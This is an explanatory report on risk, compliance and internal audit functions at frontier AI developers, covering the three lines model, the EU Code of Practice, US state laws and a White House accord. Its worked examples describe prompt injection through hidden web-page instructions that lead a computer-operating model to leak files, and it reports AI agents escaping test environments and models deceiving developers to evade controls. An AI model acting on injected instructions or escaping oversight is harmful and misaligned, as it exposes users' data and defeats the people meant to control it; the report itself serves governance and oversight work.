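# Risk management and compliance functions at frontier AI developers: what they are expected to do and how they fail

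## What risk management, compliance and internal audit are

Risk management, compliance and internal audit are three ways a large company oversees itself. Risk management staff set the method for assessing risks, monitor those risks, and challenge the people who take them. Compliance staff make sure the company follows the law, regulators' orders and its own published commitments. Internal auditors, who work independently of management, test whether the company's safeguards work and report their findings to the board of directors. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, describes all three in its summary of good practice for banks, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023).

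Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, now face similar expectations. They also have strong commercial reasons to release each model quickly. A company can employ capable people in all three functions and still release the product they warned about. The practical question is what conditions these functions must meet to stop a harmful deployment.

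### Risk, controls and tolerance

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can operate a computer on its own. A user gives it a task, such as tidying a project folder and emailing the client, and the model carries it out by reading the screen, moving the cursor, typing, opening files and running programs. A criminal could use the model to break into other people's computers. A web page could contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user, causing it to send private files to a stranger. The model could also delete the wrong folder by mistake.

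Two definitions of risk are in use, and they apply differently to this release. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose vocabulary appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. Safety standards define it more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the safety definition because the aim is to protect people. If the company aims to launch by March, a late launch is a risk under the ISO definition and competes for attention with the stolen files, but it is not a risk under the safety definition.

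A control is any technical or organisational measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Examples include training the model to refuse requests for help with hacking, running a second program that monitors the model and can halt it, and requiring two executives to sign before launch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) groups controls by whether they apply to the model, the technical systems around it, or the company's governance. The ISO vocabulary includes a note that controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect.

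Residual risk is what remains after the company has applied its controls, and risk tolerance is the amount of a given risk that it has decided in advance to accept. Some invented figures show how the terms fit together. Say that users give the model ten million tasks a day and that, with no controls, it would wrongly delete files in one task out of every 100,000. That makes 100 wrongful deletions a day, which risk managers call the inherent risk. The developer adds a step in which the model must ask the user before it deletes anything, and its engineers report that the step prevents nine wrongful deletions in ten. The residual risk is then

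10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 10 deletions a day.

If the company's tolerance is twenty a day, the release passes. But if the step really prevents only six in ten, the residual risk is forty a day, twice the tolerance, and the release should not go ahead. The model is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how accurately somebody measured that one control.

The figure of ten a day covers only the dangers that someone thought to look for, but residual risk can also include risk that nobody has identified, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text. Accidental deletions are easy to count because they are frequent and much alike, but a single catastrophic misuse of the same model has no daily rate.

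The professions define "tolerance" differently. In the ISO vocabulary it is an organisation's readiness to bear residual risk to achieve its objectives. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) it is acceptable variation in performance. Neither definition covers when a tolerance should be set, but it is useful only if it is set before the company sees the test results, because afterwards the company can always pick a number it has already met.

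### Three questions about one release

The risk function assesses how much harm the computer-operating model could do and whether that much is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues divide this work into five stages. In planning, the company decides what to assess and how much risk to accept (here, the twenty deletions a day). In identification, staff list what could go wrong and which controls already exist. In analysis, they estimate likelihood and severity. In evaluation, they compare those estimates with the criteria set in planning, and in mitigation, they reduce any risk that is too high. At a bank, a chief risk officer leads this work. According to the BIS summary, the officer should have enough stature, independence and resources, and access to the board.

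The owner of the risk is still whoever has the authority and accountability to manage it, in this case perhaps the head of the product team, rather than the risk officer. The three lines model is the usual scheme for dividing work among those who own a risk, those who oversee it and those who audit both groups.

Compliance staff check whether the release would break a law or a promise. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005), an international statement of principles by bank supervisors, counts industry codes of practice and a bank's internal codes of conduct, as well as laws, among the rules compliance staff work from. It also says they should take part in developing new products and have a seat on the new products committee if the bank has one.

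Suppose our developer has publicly promised that its model will always ask before deleting a file. A risk officer could reasonably approve ten deletions a day, because that is within tolerance. But if they happen because the model sometimes deletes without asking, each one breaks the promise, and the compliance officer should object. Conversely, a release may breach no law or commitment, because nobody has yet written a rule about that kind of model, and still be far too dangerous.

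Internal auditors check whether safeguards work as management says they do. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that the chief risk officer tells the board the current level of risk, while the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that report. Boards need this second opinion because many directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, and an executive whose career would benefit from a launch may play down the danger. Auditors provide assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement that controls work as claimed, made by someone who does not run them.

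In the example, the auditor can check the engineers' claim that the step prevents nine in ten wrongful deletions without making her own estimate. She asks how they measured it and learns that they tested only deletions made with the mouse. When the model deletes files by typing a command, the question often doesn't appear, and across both methods the step prevents six in ten wrongful deletions. The board now knows that the risk function relied on a wrong figure when it gave its approval, and that the company has been breaking its promise more often than its compliance staff believed.

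In this report, "internal audit" means a function that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Schuett points out that people also use the term for any audit by a company's own employees. The two meanings are easy to confuse at AI companies. For example, engineers who try to misuse an unreleased model and send their findings to the head of research have done an internal audit only in the broader sense.

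Some boundaries between the three are firmer than others. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision lets a bank place its compliance staff inside its operational risk function, since the two jobs are closely related. But it wants compliance and internal audit kept separate, because the auditors have to review the compliance staff's work.

Two other groups at a frontier developer do work that outsiders easily confuse with risk management, compliance and internal audit. Safety researchers invent safeguards, such as a way to train the model to ignore hidden instructions on a web page. Security staff run some of the safeguards. They protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, decide which employees can access an unreleased model, and monitor the logs for signs of abuse. Because both groups build or operate controls, a risk officer should challenge their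 work and an auditor should test it. The researcher who designed the confirmation step is a poor choice to certify it, even though they can explain it best. An AI company can unintentionally blur the line between building safeguards and checking them, because the people who know enough to design a safeguard are often the only ones who know how to test one.

### Where the functions came from

Each of the three functions grew out of a different problem. For internal auditing, the problem was the size of companies. Merchants checked receipts for grain in antiquity, but according to the Institute of Internal Auditors (2021), the practice grew mainly in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when companies with thousands of employees in many places needed systems of control. Gomez and colleagues date the discipline to the 1930s. It became an organised profession in 1941, when Victor Brink published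 the first major book on the subject and founded the institute in New York with John Thurston and Robert Milne. The institute had 24 charter members and now has more than 210,000 members.

Compliance grew in response to scandals. Lawyers used to handle it field by field, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers. Antitrust lawyers did antitrust compliance and saw no connection between their work and that of colleagues who dealt with bribery or pollution. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2021) traces the change to 1975, when a congressional subcommittee was investigating two oil companies and two defence contractors over foreign bribery. This led to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which required companies to keep proper books and internal controls. In the early 1980s, it emerged that defence contractors had been vastly overcharging the Pentagon. One of them, General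 Dynamics, set up the first business ethics office in 1985, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Timeline of Business Ethics and Compliance*.

The strongest push for compliance programmes came from criminal sentencing. Federal guidelines for sentencing organisations took effect in the United States on 1 November 1991 (Jackson and Grilli, *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*). Under this approach, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) describes as "carrot and stick", a convicted company could expect a lower fine if it already had an effective compliance programme. Expectations rose again after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

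Chief risk officers are the newest of the three. Power (2005), in *Organizational responses to risk*, reports wide agreement that James Lam of GE Capital was the first to hold the title, in 1993. American financial institutions led in adopting it from the mid-1990s, according to The CFO's *Rise of the chief risk officer*. Another round of hiring followed the subprime mortgage losses of 2007. *Everyone loves a chief risk officer*, a trade press report at the time, describes new appointments at JP Morgan Chase and Citigroup, and a Citigroup task force to find out how the bank's risk analysts had been so wrong.

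This history shaped the purpose of these functions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defines compliance risk as the risk of sanctions, financial loss or reputational damage to the bank itself. Schuett, by contrast, wants internal audit at AI companies to protect large groups of people, and sets aside the company's own losses. A bank that lets a trader exceed his limit may lose money directly, so it has a selfish reason to enforce the limit. An AI developer's selfish reason to prevent misuse of its model is weaker, because the harm can fall mostly on people outside the company.

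### Safety frameworks and the path to release

A frontier developer usually sets out its rules for dangerous models in a safety framework, a published policy stating which safeguards each capability threshold triggers and who decides. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. For the computer-operating model, the threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If the model reached it, the developer might release it only to vetted customers and might need to protect its weights more heavily against theft. Gomez and colleagues note that recent models have already crossed thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections.

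A capability threshold is an imperfect substitute for a limit on risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside circumstances, such as who is likely to attack whom. Publishing a framework also doesn't mean that a company has the staff to enforce it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no mention of a central risk function in xAI's framework.

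A framework ties its safeguards and decisions to stages in a model's life. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse certain requests. Staff test it for dangerous capabilities during and after this training, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. The next stage is internal deployment, often well before the public hears of the model, when the company's employees use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. The company then releases the model, perhaps to a few selected customers at first and later to everyone. After release, a developer can still restrict or withdraw a model that it runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

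Checks made only at release can come too late. Gomez and colleagues list several harms that can occur earlier: employees may misuse a model, outsiders may steal it, and a model that acts autonomously may do damage. During internal deployment, our computer-operating model may be working on the developer's servers, alongside the company's code, before anyone has finished the confirmation step meant for customers. A risk officer who first sees the model in the week before launch can keep it from the public but cannot undo what it did inside the company. Frequent releases also make oversight harder. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who reviewed releases once a year would arrive after about three had gone out.

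## Dividing the work among owners, overseers and auditors

A product head, a risk officer, a compliance officer and an auditor are all involved in the same release, so a company has to settle who decides, who may object and who tells the board. Many large companies use the three lines model for this. The model is mainly a way to assign jobs, though its name suggests three successive barriers against danger.

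### The 2013 version and its revision

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) set out the standard way to divide this work in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013). Operational managers are the first line. They own the risks, which means they design the controls, run them daily and fix them when they fail. The second line consists of the risk and compliance functions and the staff who monitor financial reporting. They provide methods and training, monitor how well the first line's controls work, and warn managers about new problems. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board assurance about the work of the other two.

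The second line reports mainly to senior management, although in some industries compliance staff report directly to the board. Internal audit has its own reporting line to the board. The IIA warned that risk and compliance staff "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board because they may step in and change the controls themselves. In this version, the three lines exclude the board and senior management, whom they exist to serve, as well as outside auditors and regulators.

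The scheme is older than the IIA's paper. According to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023), it was probably first mentioned in 2003, either in a report by Britain's financial regulator or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. It spread after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when bank supervisors began to recommend it. Huibers surveyed internal audit professionals in 166 countries in 2015, and three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisations followed it.

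In July 2020 the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) dropped "of Defense" from the name of the Three Lines of Defense model. The IIA (2020) explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. Its British counterpart, the Chartered IIA, gave a similar reason in *Explained* (2020), saying that the word "defence" suggested controlling and avoiding risk.

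The IIA also changed what it meant by a "line". In 2013 it said risk management was normally strongest with three separate lines, and it allowed lines to be combined only in exceptional situations. In the current text, updated in September 2024, it treats the lines as roles rather than departments, and people carry out these roles at the same time rather than in sequence. A company may blend first-line and second-line roles or separate them, and one person may hold both. A company that wants a more independent second line can still have its chief risk officer report directly to the board, and the law requires such arrangements at some regulated financial institutions.

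Internal audit stayed independent of management. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet the head without management present. Auditors may not provide assurance on an activity they run or recently ran, so the board has to find a qualified outsider to provide it. The IIA also holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting line.

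### The three lines at an AI company

When Schuett applied the model to AI companies in 2023, he found no sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI labs had adopted it. In his proposal, research and product teams are the first line. The manager of each AI product at a large technology company, or the lead researcher on each project at a smaller lab, is most immediately responsible for its risks. Above them, one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer, has ultimate responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting that responsibility between two executives because that can dilute it.

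The chief risk officer's team and the legal and compliance team form the second line. Lawyers belong there if they only advise, but they are part of the first line if they are responsible for making sure the company complies. Schuett would generally not assign safety, ethics and policy teams to the second line, since they rarely think of risk management as their responsibility.

For the third line, internal audit, Schuett recommends that large companies have their existing auditors examine AI, because those auditors often neglect the harm it could do to society. Small labs usually have no internal auditors, so he recommends that they set up a team or give at least one person the task.

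Schuett thinks one of the best arguments for the three lines model is that internal auditors can find risk practices that look good on paper but do not work. He also expects the model to close gaps in risk coverage. A gap can arise when nobody is responsible for a risk, which is most likely when the harm is diffuse, or when two teams each assume the other is handling it. It can also arise when the person responsible lacks the expertise, information or time to do the job. The company may then judge an AI model's total risk acceptable because the assessment left out a whole category of harm. Under the three lines model, every risk should have an owner close to it, specialists who support that owner, and an auditor who looks for what both have missed.

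It is unclear how common such gaps are, or whether they concern more than minor risks. Schuett thinks it plausible that they caused at least a few of the many failures listed in the public AI Incident Database, some of which are classed as severe, but he concedes that no public data shows this. He also accepts that a good organisational chart is useless without able and willing people, though he thinks even able people will miss things if their responsibilities are unclear.

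### One release, step by step

The computer-operating model discussed earlier could follow instructions hidden in something it reads. In this example, which uses an invented company and figures, the company has decided in advance that the model may follow at most 2 per cent of the hidden instructions in a test.

The research team trains the model to ignore such instructions and then tests it on 500 web pages that contain them. The model follows them on five pages, or 1 per cent. The head of product, who owns the risk, enters the risk in the risk register, a running list of each known risk with its owner, estimate and controls. He then sends a release request, with the test report attached, to the chief technology officer and the risk team.

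A risk officer reads the report and notices that every attack was plain text on a web page, although customers will also let the model open emails and look at images. The IIA's list of second-line tasks includes testing and challenge but not the power to delay a launch, so this company's own rules let the risk team demand more tests. She demands a test of 500 attacks delivered through emails and images. Of these, 35 (7 per cent) succeed, and the request goes back to the product team.

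The engineers add a filter that scans everything the model reads. When they repeat the new tests, the model obeys eight times, or 1.6 per cent of the time. The risk officer writes a review that records the first result, her objection, the later results and the condition that the filter must stay on for every customer. She sends it to the head of product and to the chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Compliance staff write a separate opinion on whether the release would break a law or a published promise. The chief technology officer reads both documents and approves the launch. He and the head of product still own the risk, even though the risk officer has reviewed it.

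Four months later the internal auditors examine the release. They compare the live system with the condition in the risk officer's review and find the filter switched off for three large customers who had complained that it slowed the model down. The product and risk teams had each thought the other was checking the condition. The auditors send their report to the board's audit committee and to management, which must propose a repair and a date. They do not switch the filter back on themselves, because they would then be auditing their own work.

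The second line caught a weak test before launch, and the audit found a gap that opened afterwards. But for up to four months those three customers had a model that the company would not have approved. The third line checks periodically, so someone in the first or second line also needs to check every day any condition that matters every day.

### People who fit more than one line

Engineers who measure how well their own filter works are doing ordinary first-line testing, which the company needs. It is a problem if management also counts their result as the second-line review. The IIA's revision allows one team to hold both roles, but someone still has to challenge the result. The risk team could do this by writing its own attacks and keeping them secret from the engineers until the test.

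Software can create the same problem. The accountants' body ICAEW notes in *Unpicking the Three Lines* that companies now often automate second-line compliance checks and run them continuously alongside the first line. At an AI developer, such a check might be a program that monitors the model and halts it when it does something suspicious. If the risk team operates the program, the team is running a control, and another group should test it.

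A safety researcher who sits on the release committee is harder to assign to a line, but Schuett's distinction for lawyers offers a workable answer. If she only advises the committee, she is doing second-line work, but if she votes on the release, she shares in a management decision and cannot also be its independent challenger. She also should not join a later audit of that release. Removing her from the committee could deprive it of the person who best understands the model. Staff at financial firms described the same difficulty in interviews reported by Enterprise Risk (2020), a risk managers' magazine. They said a gap in knowledge between the first and second lines made it hard to keep risk staff independent. A company could keep her as a voting member and have someone else write the second-line review.

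A small company may have no second line. In 2013 the IIA wanted every organisation to have all three lines in some form, but accepted that a small one might combine some of them. If it does, the board should know about the combination and its effects, and the company should consider separating the roles later. A company without internal audit should explain to its stakeholders how it will get adequate assurance. A forty-person developer could give one employee the second-line role and hire an outside auditor. Small size is a weak excuse for doing less, because a company with few employees can still train a model that endangers millions of people.

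### Blurred responsibility and false security

The strongest criticism of the three lines comes from banking. After the LIBOR scandal, in which banks manipulated a benchmark interest rate, the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards published *Changing banking for good* (2013). According to the Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit*, the Commission concluded that the three lines had failed partly because banks had blurred them. Front-line staff, whom the banks paid for bringing in revenue, also had more status than compliance, risk and audit staff.

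The Commission wanted the lines kept separate, with control functions having distinct authority and particular non-executive directors bearing personal responsibility. It also wanted banks to assign key responsibilities to named senior people who had formally accepted them. *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* quotes its reasoning: "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". In the example, naming a person responsible for the filter condition would have helped more than adding another committee. The IIA's 2020 revision fits poorly with the Commission's wish for separate lines, because it treats blending the first and second lines as an ordinary choice.

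*Three Lines of Defence* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018) reports the argument that spreading responsibility for risk across three groups reduces accountability, and asks whether the system provides a false sense of security. For example, a product head may sign a weak release request because he expects the risk team to catch any mistake, while the risk team assumes that nobody would submit a request they had not checked. The paper also notes that outsiders do little to validate firms' controls.

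Individual banks have shown other weaknesses. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes how Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, kept unauthorised positions for more than a year. Second-line staff asked him several times about irregularities in his trades, but he lied to them, and they lacked the skill or standing to challenge his answers forcefully enough. At UBS, internal auditors found weaknesses in the controls of the trading desk for American mortgage derivatives, then took months to finish their report.

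Arndorfer and Minto also blame pay. Banks rewarded first-line staff for revenue, and senior, well-paid people preferred the first line to the second. Arndorfer and Minto suggest small bonuses, paid only after an employee has met a control objective. An AI developer that promotes product managers for shipping quickly gives them a similar incentive to treat the risk review as an obstacle.

Defenders of the scheme reply that companies have adopted it badly. Daisley, McGuire and colleagues argue in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?* that the foundations are sound and that half-hearted adoption produces poor results. Banks have struggled to make the scheme work. According to the Risk.net article *The three lines of defence: a Sisyphean labour?*, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander were among many that revised their frameworks, by adding intermediate lines or by assigning people according to their activity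 rather than their department. The defence is plausible, but it makes the scheme hard to test because any failure can be blamed on poor adoption.

### A fourth line outside the company

All three lines work for the company they are supposed to restrain. Arndorfer and Minto therefore propose a fourth line for banks and insurers, made up of external auditors and government supervisors who would regularly exchange information with internal auditors. For example, a supervisor who learned early that internal auditors had found weak controls at a trading desk could ask about them before they led to losses.

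The plan needs rules about who may see which information. In some countries, external auditors who pass confidential information to a supervisor risk a lawsuit. Arndorfer and Minto also warn that more disclosure can make controls worse if it leads those involved to change their behaviour. According to Schuett, Davies and Zhivitskaya object that extra lines would over-complicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want the change. The IIA had already accepted in 2013 that outside auditors and regulators could count as additional lines, though it noted that they generally gather less risk information than the company's own staff.

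For an AI developer, who can create the lines of defense matters more than how many there are. A company can set up the first three itself, but it cannot give itself a supervisor with the legal power to demand documents and order changes.

### Evidence that the division works

There is very little evidence that dividing the work this way reduces harm. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the three lines model lowers risk or keeps boards better informed, and found none. The closest study, by Andersen and colleagues (2022), linked first-line and second-line practices at the 500 largest companies in Denmark to better financial performance, but a company can perform better financially without doing less harm to outsiders.

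The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed the heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. This result rests on perceptions, and the study did not test whether the whole three-part division was responsible. Schuett also cites other studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better prevention and detection of fraud.

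Bank scandals are weak evidence against the three lines model, since the banks may have applied it badly. Many companies use the model, but this is weak support because they may simply be keeping what they already have. Better evidence would be hard to get because researchers cannot easily assign companies at random to different structures, and two companies that both claim to have three lines may have little in common. Schuett cautions that even good results from banks might not transfer, because AI companies are organised around research and the risks of a general-purpose technology are broader. He acknowledges that his case for adopting the model rests on plausibility.

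## What laws and voluntary commitments require

Governments can give a developer an outside supervisor, which it cannot create for itself. The European Union has done so, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Developers have older duties under company law and stock exchange rules, which were not written with AI in mind. Most of these laws, rules and commitments require a company to have a process for managing risk but let it decide how much power to give the people who run that process.

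### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale harms that come with such advanced capabilities), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A separate Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, mentions a chief risk officer and an internal auditor, while the Act's rules for these models do not. Signing the Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but a company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the Code.

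Commitment 8 of the Code, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the company to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving the board assurance that the whole process is adequate.

The Code presumes that a developer has met this requirement if it adopts an arrangement close to the three lines model:

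- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees risk management.
- The executives who run research or product development own the risks, and assign parts of the job to managers below them.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the owners and conducts risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development.
- A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, provides assurance to the board with the help of an internal audit function "or equivalent".

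The company in the earlier example, where the head of product owned the risk and a separate risk team challenged his test, would fit this arrangement if its chief risk officer were one of its top executives. A company whose head of research also signed off the risk assessments would lose the presumption, but could still argue that its own division of work suited its structure. The underlying requirement is looser than the model arrangement and gives internal auditors a role only "if available". Small and medium-sized companies can let a single director oversee the risk and have the board review the process periodically.

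Boards must also oversee whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is included because tests for dangerous capabilities need the same chips that researchers want for training. The Code sets no minimum for any of these resources, so whether a six-person risk team is too small would depend on what is "appropriate" for the model.

The Code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against employees who take well-founded information about systemic risks to the authorities. These are examples, so a company that lacks one of them has not necessarily broken its commitment. Separate EU law on whistleblowers still applies.

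Under the strictest rule, Commitment 4, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. That determination must include a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do and users can get around safeguards. If the risks are too high, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and where necessary restrict or withdraw the model. The rule covers internal deployment as well as public release.

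But the developer writes the criteria for what is acceptable, and Commitment 4 does not specify who applies them. The developer only has to explain afterwards how it made the decision, in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and the rest up to 15 business days later.

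The Code gives compliance staff two recurring jobs. At least once a year after a model goes on the market, the company must review its safety framework and list any failures to follow it. The company must also report serious incidents. If its model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the first report is due within two days. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

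The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If an engineer sees on Monday that the computer-operating model has broken into another firm's network but doesn't tell the compliance team until the following Monday, the company may already have missed the deadline, even if the team files its report within the hour.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million.

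These penalties are for breaching the Act, and the Code has none of its own. To fine a signatory that left its chief risk officer's post empty, the Commission would probably have to show that the company had also breached a duty under the Act, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk. Following the Code is not a complete defence either, since under its stated objectives, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

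The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show that it does, but it has not made the code's promise to appoint people to manage risk.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office had asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor those models after release. In early November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Both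 had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Reporting deadlines only work if companies notice incidents, and Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

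Any such case must settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the voluntary Code covers more than the Act, because its signatories have promised to manage risk throughout development. A risk officer who objects to an unsafe internal test may therefore be able to cite the company's promise even when the Act does not yet apply.

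### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, review safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The framework must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company does all this.

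SB 53 leaves the choice of practices to the developer, which could describe an independent risk officer with a veto over releases or a monthly meeting of the executives who want to launch. Once the developer has published its description, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the company departs from it. Critics have already alleged breaches. The threat of penalties also gives company lawyers a reason to keep the description vague, because "we consult relevant experts before deployment" is much harder to break than "the chief risk officer must approve every deployment in writing".

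California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority that can respond. California defines these incidents more narrowly than the EU Code does. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, though one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If the computer-operating model broke into another firm's network and copied some files, the EU's five-day deadline could apply while California's 15-day one might not.

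SB 53 is more specific about internal reporting. Large developers must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and violations of the law. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except those the report accuses. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. These rights belong to staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a product engineer who happens to discover a danger may not have them.

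California followed SB 53 with two laws in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. As introduced, AB 1405 required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also collect reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813 originally proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, with some protection against lawsuits for developers whose models passed. Neither original bill gave a developer's own risk staff any new authority.

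New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee developers.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, whereas SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties. A yearly audit would give the board a regular outside opinion, though the developer may release several models between audits.

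### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The accord's signatories committed to four "layers of controls and audits" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The first is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking into systems. In the second layer, an internal team makes sure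 that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else and ensures that the company acts on them.

This resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added, but the second layer blurs the distinction between checking controls and ensuring repairs, because the accord assigns both to one internal team. Internal auditors report a weakness and leave the repair to management. The accord does not require the internal team to be independent of management, so a company could fill this layer with risk staff who report to the head of research.

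Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The accord has no legal force, and an analysis in the National Law Review lists other gaps. No agency supervises compliance, and there is no penalty for a breach. The text sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, prescribes no testing methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. It also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. It is also unclear whether outsiders can trust an auditor whom the company chooses and pays.

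A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements that affected its share price. Both would need a specific claim that turned out to be false, and the accord is worded so generally that it makes few.

On 3 December 2026 administration officials met the companies again and set dates. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies have until 31 December 2026 to set up internal teams and appoint outside auditors to check the safety of their models. By the same day they are to announce a process for internal controls that monitor their models' alignment and keep the models from entering technical systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January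 2027. The wording is weaker for the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord.

Because of the order of these dates, an auditor hired in December may have no agreed standard to audit against until the end of January. The board committee could meet within weeks of the auditor's appointment, when it may have little to review beyond evidence that the company has set up the internal team and signed a contract. It will take much longer to find out whether the team can make a product manager fix a faulty control.

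### Financial controls and stock exchange rules

Publicly traded American companies already have audited controls and audit committees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify financial reports and tell the external auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls over financial reporting. Management assesses those controls every year, and at larger companies the external auditor gives its own opinion on them. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

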